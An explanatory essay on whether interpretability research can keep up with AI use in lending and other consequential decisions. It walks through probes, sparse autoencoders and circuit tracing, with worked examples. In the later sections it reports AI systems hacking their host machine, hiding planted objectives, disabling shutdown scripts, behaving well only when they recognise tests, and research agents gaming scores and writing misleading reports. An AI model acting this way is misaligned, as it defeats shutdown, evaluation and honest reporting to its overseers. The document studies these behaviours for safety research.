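# Whether Understanding of AI Models Can Keep Pace with Their Use in Consequential Decisions

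## What it means to understand a model, and what "keeping pace" requires

Banks use learned models to estimate which borrowers will default, hospitals use them to help read scans, and public agencies use them to choose which claims to investigate. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than from rules a person wrote. Nobody, including the people who trained it, can fully explain how the numbers in a large model lead to its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is a research field that tries to explain this by identifying the internal parts and steps that produce a model's behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether the field can do so soon enough, or well enough, to support consequential decisions, meaning decisions that materially affect someone's health, money, liberty or access to services.

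*The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver. A programmer wrote that feature on purpose, and another programmer can find the lines of code. A learned model, such as Anthropic's Claude, has no such lines. Amodei repeats a saying of his co-founder Chris Olah, that these systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the model's architecture, its data and a training procedure, which adjusts the model's numbers until the outputs improve.

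### A model of eight numbers

In an invented example, a lender's model takes three facts about an applicant: the number of credit enquiries in the past six months, the years at the present address, and the share of income spent on debt payments. The model has two neurons, which are computing units that each output a single number.

- Neuron A outputs enquiries minus years at the address minus 1, or zero if that comes out negative.
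- Neuron B outputs 10 times the debt share minus 2, or zero if that comes out negative.
- The model then computes a total, 0.6 × A + 0.3 × B − 3.3, and a standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−total)), turns the total into a probability of default.

The multipliers and constants are the model's weights. Neurons that sit side by side, like A and B, form a layer. Large networks stack many layers, each working on the outputs of the one before.

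Now someone applies for a $9,000 car loan. They have four recent enquiries, have lived at their address for one year, and spend 30 percent of their income on debts. Neuron A outputs 2, neuron B outputs 1, the total is −1.8, and the estimated chance of default is 14 percent. The lender refuses anyone above 10 percent, so it refuses this loan.

The whole model consists of eight numbers: 1, −1, −1, 10, −2, 0.6, 0.3 and −3.3. Together with the formulas, they describe it completely, and anyone can use them to recompute the refusal. But the numbers mean very little until a reader notices that neuron A switches on only when enquiries outnumber years at the address by more than one, which picks out people who have just moved and are looking for credit. Working that out takes about a minute with eight numbers, but Amodei describes modern systems as vast matrices of billions of numbers.

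Even small models can be hard to understand. Researchers trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. They could read every weight, but understood only afterward that the network had solved the task with a Fourier transform, a technique from the mathematics of waves. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* to argue that models can reach human-level results by methods no human would use.

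One definition of understanding a network is the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it. Knowledge of mechanisms matters because anyone who has the weights can predict an output by running the model, but that gives only one answer at a time and doesn't show which cases need checking.

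### The parts researchers look for

Researchers first looked for meaning in single neurons, and they found some in image models. Amodei describes a "car detector" neuron that relied partly on input from wheel detectors in an earlier layer. But most neurons responded to several unrelated things, so researchers began studying features instead. A feature is a pattern of internal activity, usually spread over many neurons, that represents something a person can name. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models. When its researchers amplified the feature, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

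A circuit is a group of features that together carry out a step of computation. For example, when a Claude model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which combines with a "capital" feature to trigger "Austin".

The leading explanation for why a network would spread a concept over many neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping unrelated ones. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a small example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Three neurons make only three pairs, so nothing is gained yet, but ten neurons make 45 pairs and a thousand make almost half a million. The patterns become ambiguous when concepts occur together. Cat and chair together activate all three neurons, and so do cat and bread, so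 the scheme works only if few concepts are active at a time.

Superposition is still a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, points out that neurons can respond to several concepts even in networks with more neurons than they need.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to undo the overlap. It rewrites the first network's activity as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. In the miniature, the activity (1, 1, 0) would become a list with a 1 in the cat slot and zeros for chair and bread. Nobody specifies in advance what the slots mean. Training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where h is the original activity, z is the long list and D(z) is the activity rebuilt from that list. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalises large or numerous nonzero entries in the list, and λ sets the balance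 between them. People, or other AI models, then look at what activates each slot and name it.

Probes, by contrast, start with a concept the researcher already has in mind. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a three-neuron model whose activity averages (0.8, 0, 0.35) when it processes text about cats. The probe scores new activity by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching value in that pattern and adding the results. Activity of (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) scores 0.83, so the text is probably about cats, while (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08, so it probably isn't. Real probes are simple classifiers that learn such a pattern from labelled examples. A high score means that the information is present in the model, but not necessarily that the model uses it.

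Researchers find that out by intervening, for example through ablation, which means switching off part of a model to see what changes. The result can contradict what the part's name suggests. When Anthropic studied cases in which its Mythos model tried to hack the computer it was running on, the active features included ones for security risks and unsafe code. According to Astral Codex Ten, blocking them made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had been helping to restrain it.

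### Three answers to one refusal

The car-loan applicant asks why the loan was refused. One answer describes the mechanism, which is that neuron A had an activation of 2 because four enquiries against one year at the address met its condition. Ablation confirms that this caused the refusal. With A switched off, the estimate drops from 14 to 5 percent and the loan is approved. Switching off B instead lowers the estimate only to 11 percent, and the loan is still refused.

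Another answer is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the fact, here by replacing each input in turn with an average applicant's value. Suppose the average applicant has one enquiry, six years at the address and a debt share of 25 percent. Replacing either the enquiries or the years at the address cuts the estimate by about 9 points, while replacing the debt share cuts it by less than 2. The explanation therefore lists recent enquiries and length of residence as equally important, with debt far behind. This is accurate but incomplete, because it makes the two inputs look like separate problems when they form one joint condition, which the applicant could escape by changing either of them.

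The lender can also point to the model's record. Suppose that, before setting the cut-off at 10 percent, it lent to 2,000 people whose risk of default the model put between 12 and 16 percent. If 290 of them defaulted, the rate was 14.5 percent, about what the model predicted. The lender therefore has a reason to rely on the score, but the applicant learns nothing from the record about their own case.

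A real lender would find the mechanism harder to work out. The model might not be a neural network. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a paper on explaining credit models, reports that large collections of decision trees dominate credit benchmarks, and that the standard practice is to fit whatever performs best and attach a post-hoc explanation. The mechanistic research that exists in finance concentrates on language models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), for example, applies mechanistic methods to them for tasks that include credit risk analysis.

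### Who needs which answer

A developer needs to know the mechanism when something has gone wrong or when tests can't settle a question. Suppose the lender worries that its model infers applicants' ethnicity from other data and uses it. Behavioural tests might catch the model doing this, but Barez and colleagues note that such tests can only confirm that a capability is present, and that verifying its absence requires looking inside the model. They add that this analysis takes a lot of computing and researchers' time, which makes it a poor fit for routine questions.

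Bank supervisors mostly want to see a model's track record, plus some assurance that its design is sensible. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks in the United States, issued *Model Risk Management* (2026) jointly with two other federal regulators. This guidance covers checks on "conceptual soundness", roughly whether a model's design suits its purpose, and "outcomes analysis", which compares predictions with what happened. Banks face no supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance, and it doesn't cover generative AI. Supervisors also have an interest, as *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* puts it, in whether the reason a lender states is the operative one, which a good track record can't show.

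The loan officer has to decide whether to trust this score for this person. The record helps, and so does a short list of inputs to check, since four credit enquiries might be a single car loan search that the credit bureau counted four times. Raw output from a post-hoc method is less useful. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) describes its rankings and contribution values as hard to interpret and act on.

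The explanation the applicant can demand depends on where they live. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the US rule, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors it actually scored. It need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can cite "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The bureau thinks giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Lenders may choose among methods for picking the reasons, and one acceptable method is to select the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average. This assumes each factor has its own score, as on a points-based scorecard. But in the invented model, enquiries and residence share neuron A, and there is no clean way to divide its effect between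 them.

European applicants can ask for more under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023). When a lender uses automated processing to assess someone, that person can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation, including the logic involved, give their own point of view, and request a review. These rules began to apply on 20 November 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023), they exclude home loans and credit above €100,000.

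Amodei writes that opacity is a legal obstacle in mortgage assessment because the law requires explainable decisions. That claim needs qualifying for the United States, at least, where the commentary requires lenders to give accurate principal reasons, which is much less than explaining the model's mechanism. But somebody has to know that the reasons are accurate, and that may be the hard part when the model is opaque.

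### Three comparisons inside "keeping pace"

Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. For a bank or a hospital, "keeping pace" involves three separate comparisons, and a model can pass one but fail another.

Coverage is the share of a model's computation that someone can explain. One way to measure it is to remove the unexplained part and see how much of the model's behaviour remains. The result depends heavily on the cases chosen. An account of the lender's model that includes neuron A but omits B gets the car-loan refusal right. It fails for an applicant with no enquiries who spends 70 percent of their income on debts. The full model puts this applicant at 14 percent too, entirely because of B, while the partial account gives 4 percent and would approve the loan.

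Speed is how long an explanation takes relative to how long the developer keeps the model in use. If the lender retrains every 13 weeks, an analysis that takes six weeks is useful for the remaining seven, and one that takes four months is finished only after the lender has replaced the model it describes. Barez and colleagues observe that a change in a model's weights can change its mechanisms without affecting measured performance, so an explanation can become outdated without anyone noticing. How much work each new version needs depends on how much of the old explanation still applies.

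Another criterion is fit, meaning whether the explanation answers what the decision requires. A complete circuit diagram of the lender's model would have perfect coverage but be useless in a refusal letter. Two accurate lines might satisfy the US rule with hardly any coverage, though checking their accuracy could require more coverage.

### Four positions

Some researchers, including Amodei, think understanding could arrive in time, through tools that can examine even very advanced models for faults much as an MRI scan examines a patient. Amodei worries, though, that AI may advance too quickly for that. Others think only partial understanding is possible and would aim it at specific faults. A third group would reserve high-stakes decisions for inherently interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow how they reach each output. Still others hold that a model that has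 performed well in tests on the right cases can be fit for use even if nobody can explain it.

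## The case that understanding will arrive in time

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei argued that opacity was already keeping AI out of some high-stakes financial and safety-critical work, because developers can't fully set the limits of a model's behaviour and a small number of mistakes there could do great harm. He mainly meant generative models, since banks and hospitals do use other learned models that nobody can fully explain. Better interpretability would let developers bound the errors a model might make.

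Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", a checkup that would very probably find a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model past its safeguards. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again. He would "bet strongly" on reaching this within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

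On those dates, understanding arrives at least three years late, and Amodei's essay proposes ways to close that gap. He wants more researchers in the field, rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips to China. He thinks the controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability. That wouldn't cover even a three-year gap, so most of the difference has to come from faster research.

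Anthropic also set itself the nearer goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Its interpretability team used to work mainly towards fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. On 3 December 2026, the team announced that it now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason for the change is that developers may soon learn less from reading a model's written reasoning. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

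This retreats from full understanding but not from the 2027 goal, which was always to detect problems. Lindsey still describes an urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's internal activity, which suggests the team had not reached the goal as 2027 approached.

### How researchers trace a circuit

Much of the optimism of 2025 came from circuit tracing, the method used to find the chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

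Researchers start by building a more readable copy of the model. A transformer has attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, whose neurons process the information at each position. The researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers using features instead of neurons. They train it much like a sparse autoencoder, but it replaces the MLP layers' computation instead of only rewriting activity at one point, so researchers can follow how one feature affects another. For a small 18-layer test model, the best copy predicted the same next word or word fragment as the original on half of a varied set of prompts.

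Because half is too low for studying a particular answer, the researchers add a correction for each prompt wherever the copy departs from the original, and they hold the original's attention patterns fixed. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the corrections.

They then draw a graph of the links between active features. A link's strength is the sending feature's activation multiplied by a weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, while a "say a capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 to the same feature. The links have strengths of 2 and 1.2, so "say Austin" receives 3.2 in total, most of it from "Texas".

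Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. The researchers prune features and links that have little influence on the output, which typically removes nine-tenths of the features and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained. That can still leave hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links, so a person groups related features and labels them.

These findings describe the copy, which might work differently from the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested their account on the original. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", it gave words that weren't capitals. They then replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't produce that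 answer. The graph also contained such a direct link, so the model both reasons through the state and uses a shortcut.

This example is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic estimated that each circuit took a few hours of labour, for prompts of only tens of words. If a lender used a language model to assess applications and refused 500 people a week, tracing every refusal at three hours each would take 1,500 hours, the weekly work of about 40 analysts. Perhaps 125 applicants would get a useful explanation. The method is better suited to investigating a few suspicious cases.

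It has worked on a fault that researchers planted. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that another team had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to hide this when asked. One bias favoured poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. A feature representing these biases was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of 100 when the researchers removed the conversation format. Suppressing the bias-related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 percent. This is close to the scan Amodei wants, although the researchers knew what they were looking for.

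### Better tools since 2025

The original method showed what information attention layers moved but not why they moved it. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added attention to the graphs.

A bigger change came in May 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. One language model turns the activity into text, and another tries to rebuild the activity from that text alone. The researchers train the two together so that the rebuilt activity closely matches the original. This training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release,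 the tool revealed cases in which the model internally registered that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output.

That result partly answers a complaint from inside the field. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defended the field against its critics but admitted that he had no safety success story to point to. His example was the 2025 ChatGPT update that made the chatbot flatter its users extravagantly, an episode that Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* uses to argue that companies need to see inside their models. Potts pointed out that people noticed the flattery from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the standing instructions, and as far as the public knows, nobody analysed the model's circuits to do so. Unlike the flattery, a model's unspoken recognition that it is being tested can easily be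 missed by ordinary testing.

### Handing the work to AI agents

Goodfire, an interpretability company with a stake in optimism about the field, guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time. If a shortage of researchers is holding the field back, AI can relieve it. Language models can already label features and sort through a model's parts, and Goodfire was using AI agents for parts of its own research. Such agents should improve whenever the underlying models do. They would also have an advantage over biologists, who have to study living things through indirect measurements, because anyone studying a neural network can observe every part of it and repeat an experiment as often as the computing budget allows.

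But automation speeds up model development too. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of this effect at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

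For understanding to arrive in time, automation has to speed up interpretability more than it speeds up model development. At the favourable end of Amodei's forecast, a working scan is five years away and very powerful AI is about two years away. If automation doubles the pace of both, they take two and a half years and one year, and the scan is still late. For both to arrive at the same time, interpretability would have to speed up 2.5 times as much as model development, or five times as much if the scan needs ten years.

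The best evidence that agents can do safety research quickly is Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For every failure, the top-ranked method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

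For comparison, 28 experienced researchers also worked on seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, if agents could do interpretability research equally well at that price and speed, they would change its economics.

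However, the agents in this experiment retrained the models without explaining anything. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which can work without anyone learning why the model was sycophantic. Interpretability contributed only to the defence against jailbreaks, where agents combined retraining with edits to a direction in the model's activity that earlier researchers had linked to refusals.

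The agents also had reliable scores, which interpretability largely lacks. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests the field can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Weaker tests are risky targets for agents. When Chen and colleagues let their agents optimise for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. The researchers also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

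A good score isn't enough either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and hadn't seen the human method. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable achieved no real improvement. Both agents repeated near-identical runs to get better results by chance, and their write-ups were misleading. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better but still didn't match it.

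The tasks differed in how much invention they required. Chen's agents could adapt published methods, and mostly did, while Epoch's had to find something new. Interpretability needs both kinds of work. Agents could trace circuits for thousands more prompts, but the 2025 method would still give insight on no more than a quarter of them. Raising that share takes a better method, and Goodfire itself says the field still needs breakthroughs. So far, there is better evidence that agents can automate the labour of interpretability than that they can automate its discoveries. However, Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast" and think models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

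Misleading write-ups by AI agents are a particular problem in interpretability research. A plausible but wrong account of why a model refuses loans is harder to catch than an inflated benchmark score, which anyone can expose by rerunning the benchmark. Interventions help because they let researchers test an account without relying on the agent's report. For example, researchers can replace a model's internal representation of Texas with that of California and check whether the state capital it gives changes to Sacramento.

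### Why keep aiming at full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the field should keep aiming for a complete account of how networks work, although some researchers think it should aim for less and Google DeepMind's team has moved towards more limited goals. The essay compares existing approaches to debugging a program by printing a few values, where each printout gives a little information and the programmer guesses the rest. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing as it runs, and often reveals that several of those guesses were wrong. The difference matters most when competing explanations predict the same outward behaviour.

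The essay also argues that understanding why a safety technique works helps developers prepare for future models. A developer who has only found by trial and error that a technique works can't tell when it will stop working. Knowing why it works gives the developer a better chance of choosing techniques that will still work on the next generation of models, or at least of getting a warning before they fail.

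Researchers have made measurable progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the units that make up attention layers. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit contained over 1,500 channels, and it left out the MLP layers. The OpenAI team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the resulting circuit in a day. The team checks such a circuit by replacing everything outside it with average values and seeing whether the model still shows the behaviour.

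However, these circuits came from new models designed to be easier to read, and the essay's suggestion that the technique will extend to existing models is only a guess. The essay describes as a possible milestone a readable equivalent of GPT-1, a 2018 language model far less capable than those now in use.

One commenter on the essay doubts that the goal makes sense. No person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and answering even one question with certainty requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines the answer. Some parts of a network also compensate when researchers switch off others, so an ablation can make an important part look unimportant.

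Another commenter supports the ambitious programme because simpler tools may stop working. If developers keep selecting models that don't set off a warning signal, they may end up with models that have the problem without triggering the signal. Deeper understanding might be less vulnerable to this. But the commenter counts an approach as promising if it "could lead somewhere given 10 years of effort", perhaps with a great deal of AI labour. The essay itself allows that full understanding may be impossible. It argues for the programme because the payoff would be large, and doesn't estimate when a bank or hospital could rely on the results.

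### When a new model replaces the old one

Developers may replace a model before anyone has explained it, but optimists reply that researchers can reuse their tools on new models. Anthropic released software for using circuit tracing on other developers' models two months after publishing the method (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their text-based tool to three Claude models and released versions for popular open models.

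Some findings about one model also hold in others, though not always to the same degree. Goodfire argues that models tend to converge on similar internal structures, and cites research showing that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. Lindsey and colleagues found features that represent the same concept across several languages in both Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model, though these features were more common in Haiku.

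The trained tools themselves carry over less well from one model to another. A cross-layer transcoder imitates a single model, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that it requires significant resources up front, which are worthwhile only if it is used many times. Both halves of the text-based tool also start as copies of the model under study.

Suppose the six-week analysis of the lender's model, which is retrained every 13 weeks, consists of three weeks building the tools and three finding the important circuits. For the next version, analysts would have to rebuild the tools, but they could spend one week repeating the old interventions instead of three weeks searching. The explanation would be ready after four weeks and useful for nine, up from seven. If the interventions no longer have the expected effects, retraining has changed the circuits and analysts have to start the search again.

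## The case for partial understanding aimed at specific faults

A lender that retrains its model every quarter may not need a full explanation of each version. If it worries about one fault, such as the model working out applicants' ethnicity from other data, a reliable way to find that fault would be enough. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had given up near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its goal, and it now has narrower aims of this kind.

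### Why the team changed course

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives disappointment with the field's progress as one reason. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, but the autoencoders' reconstructions of model activity still differed from the original, and the error showed no sign of falling to zero. Researchers could measure this error but couldn't say what reducing it would allow them to do. Models had also become harder to study because they now reason at length, use tools and hold long conversations, and most existing techniques work poorly on such behaviour.

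The team could also try its tools on real cases, because more capable models had begun to show faults that until then had mostly been predictions by safety researchers, such as behaving differently when tested.

The team thinks a network contains some clear structure, which explains the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. The team's successes came from studying the clear structure, and it is willing to leave much of the tail unexplained. In the invented lender's model, neurons A and B would be the clear structure. A real model might also make hundreds of small adjustments, each affecting a handful of applicants. Someone who understood only A and B could discover that the model penalises people who have just moved, but couldn't explain every refusal.

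The Google DeepMind team wants ambitious work to continue. It calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several and wants researchers to judge it by what it helps people do. The team's priority is to make sure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most intellectual work) turns out well. It hasn't tested its approach on credit or medical decisions, but it thinks the same emphasis on measurable feedback would suit many practical goals.

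### The simplest method first

In a focused project, the team starts from a distant goal and looks for a proxy task, something it can measure on today's models that would show progress towards that goal. If the goal is to stop future models acting differently when someone tests them, the task might be to find a current model that does this and suppress the behaviour. A badly chosen task can mislead the team. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark full of admissions but miss real deception.

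Researchers may also start by exploring whatever interests them. The team aims to stop after two weeks and check whether the findings help with any measurable task. If they don't, it usually tries something else.

Once they have a task, researchers try simple methods first, such as rewording the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe. They build something more complicated only when these fail. The team took this approach with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gave the model a series of maths problems and warned that the computer would shut down before the model finished them. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, although the behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown came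 first, the model complied every time. They were able to explain the behaviour without examining the model's internal activity. But another research group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

The team's caution about complicated methods owes a lot to a disappointing result in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders could do anything useful that simpler tools couldn't. They expected an advantage on new data because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns. It should therefore suffer less from distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. Hospitals and banks face this problem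 whenever their patients or customers change.

The researchers trained probes to detect, from a language model's internal activity, whether a user was asking for something harmful. They used about 4,000 training prompts, some containing jailbreaks. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some of the test prompts were harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of words in a dangerous instruction.

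A plain probe scored 0.999 on the new data. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so this probe would misrank about one pair in a thousand. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training data. Probes that combined about 20 features did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on new data, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

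The autoencoder caused part of the trouble by discarding relevant information. When the researchers trained a plain probe on the rebuilt activity instead of the original, its score fell by about 0.001 on the training data but by 0.04 to 0.05 on the new data. A lender that checked such a tool only on past applicants would hardly notice the loss.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoder probes on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they chose the method that did best on a validation set, then measured its performance on separate test data. They did this with and without autoencoder probes among the options. Under ordinary conditions, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes slightly lowered average performance. Including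 them didn't meaningfully help when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled either. When the researchers altered the data for eight tasks, for example by changing the language, the autoencoder probes often generalised worse than plain ones.

*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how autoencoders repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a strong enough simple method to compare them with, which was not the outcome they had hoped for.

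Autoencoders helped Smith and colleagues find a mistake in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then found that only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They corrected the data before comparing methods, which also helped the plain probe, so the final scores understate the autoencoder's contribution. However, Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler methods to find similar errors.

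Nanda concludes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody expected, but work less well than simple tools when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. On this view, a bank worried that its model uses ethnicity should train a probe to detect it. The bank might use an autoencoder when a model behaves strangely and nobody can guess why.

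### A model that recognised its tests

Google DeepMind's main example of useful partial understanding is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before releasing the model in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful or deceptive actions its developers didn't intend. The measured rate unexpectedly fell to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed this recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8 percent.

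They used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. According to Nanda, they recorded the activity for two prompts, along the lines of "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and took the difference. In an invented three-neuron model, the first prompt might produce activity of (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) and the second (0.1, 0.2, 0.3), so the difference is (0.8, 0, 0.2). If the activity during an audit is (0.9, 0.6, 0.4), subtracting the difference leaves (0.1, 0.6, 0.2). The second neuron is unchanged because its activity was the same for both prompts. No autoencoder-based method beat this subtraction, despite years of work on autoencoders.

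Examining the model's internals also helped show what had happened. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model's representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and were active when researchers showed it emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. Suppressing these representations made the model mention being tested much less often and, in some cases, misbehave more.

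The audit's clearest result is that the 0 percent score was unreliable. The 8 percent figure is weaker evidence about how the model behaves in real use. The subtracted pattern might have contained something besides test recognition, and removing it could have caused misbehaviour that would never otherwise occur. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened, but says researchers need to check for it. The scenarios were also artificial. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report it published with the model, says even a perfect understanding of behaviour in contrived tests probably wouldn't justify confidence about real use.

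Suppressing test recognition doesn't always reveal worse behaviour. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers tried this on two models and found no increase in self-preservation. When they instead strengthened test recognition in one of them, a version of Llama 3.3, the model's self-preservation score fell from 56.7 to 39.9 percent. That model had rarely mentioned tests to begin with, so there may have been little recognition to suppress.

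Someone commenting on Google DeepMind's post asked why Anthropic didn't simply make Sonnet 4.5 believe it was always in a test. In the Llama experiment, pushing the model toward believing this improved its behaviour but left a lot of self-preservation.

Test recognition has already affected outside evaluators. Apollo Research tested Sonnet 4.5 and couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to test recognition, according to Fortune (2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a later case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. Anthropic reports that its newer Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more than its predecessors did, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

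The lender's eight-number model can't distinguish a test from real use, because its only inputs are three facts about each applicant. A language model that reads benefit claims might be able to, for instance if the test files are tidier than real ones.

### Searching for a planted flaw

Unlike Sonnet 4.5's auditors, the Anthropic researchers who ran another 2025 exercise knew the right answer in advance, because they had planted the flaw themselves. Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting the biases of reward models, the same kind of objective that Lindsey and colleagues later traced through features. Marks's group then asked four teams to find the flaw without telling them what it was.

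Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and did not find it. The successful teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations designed to draw out the objective.

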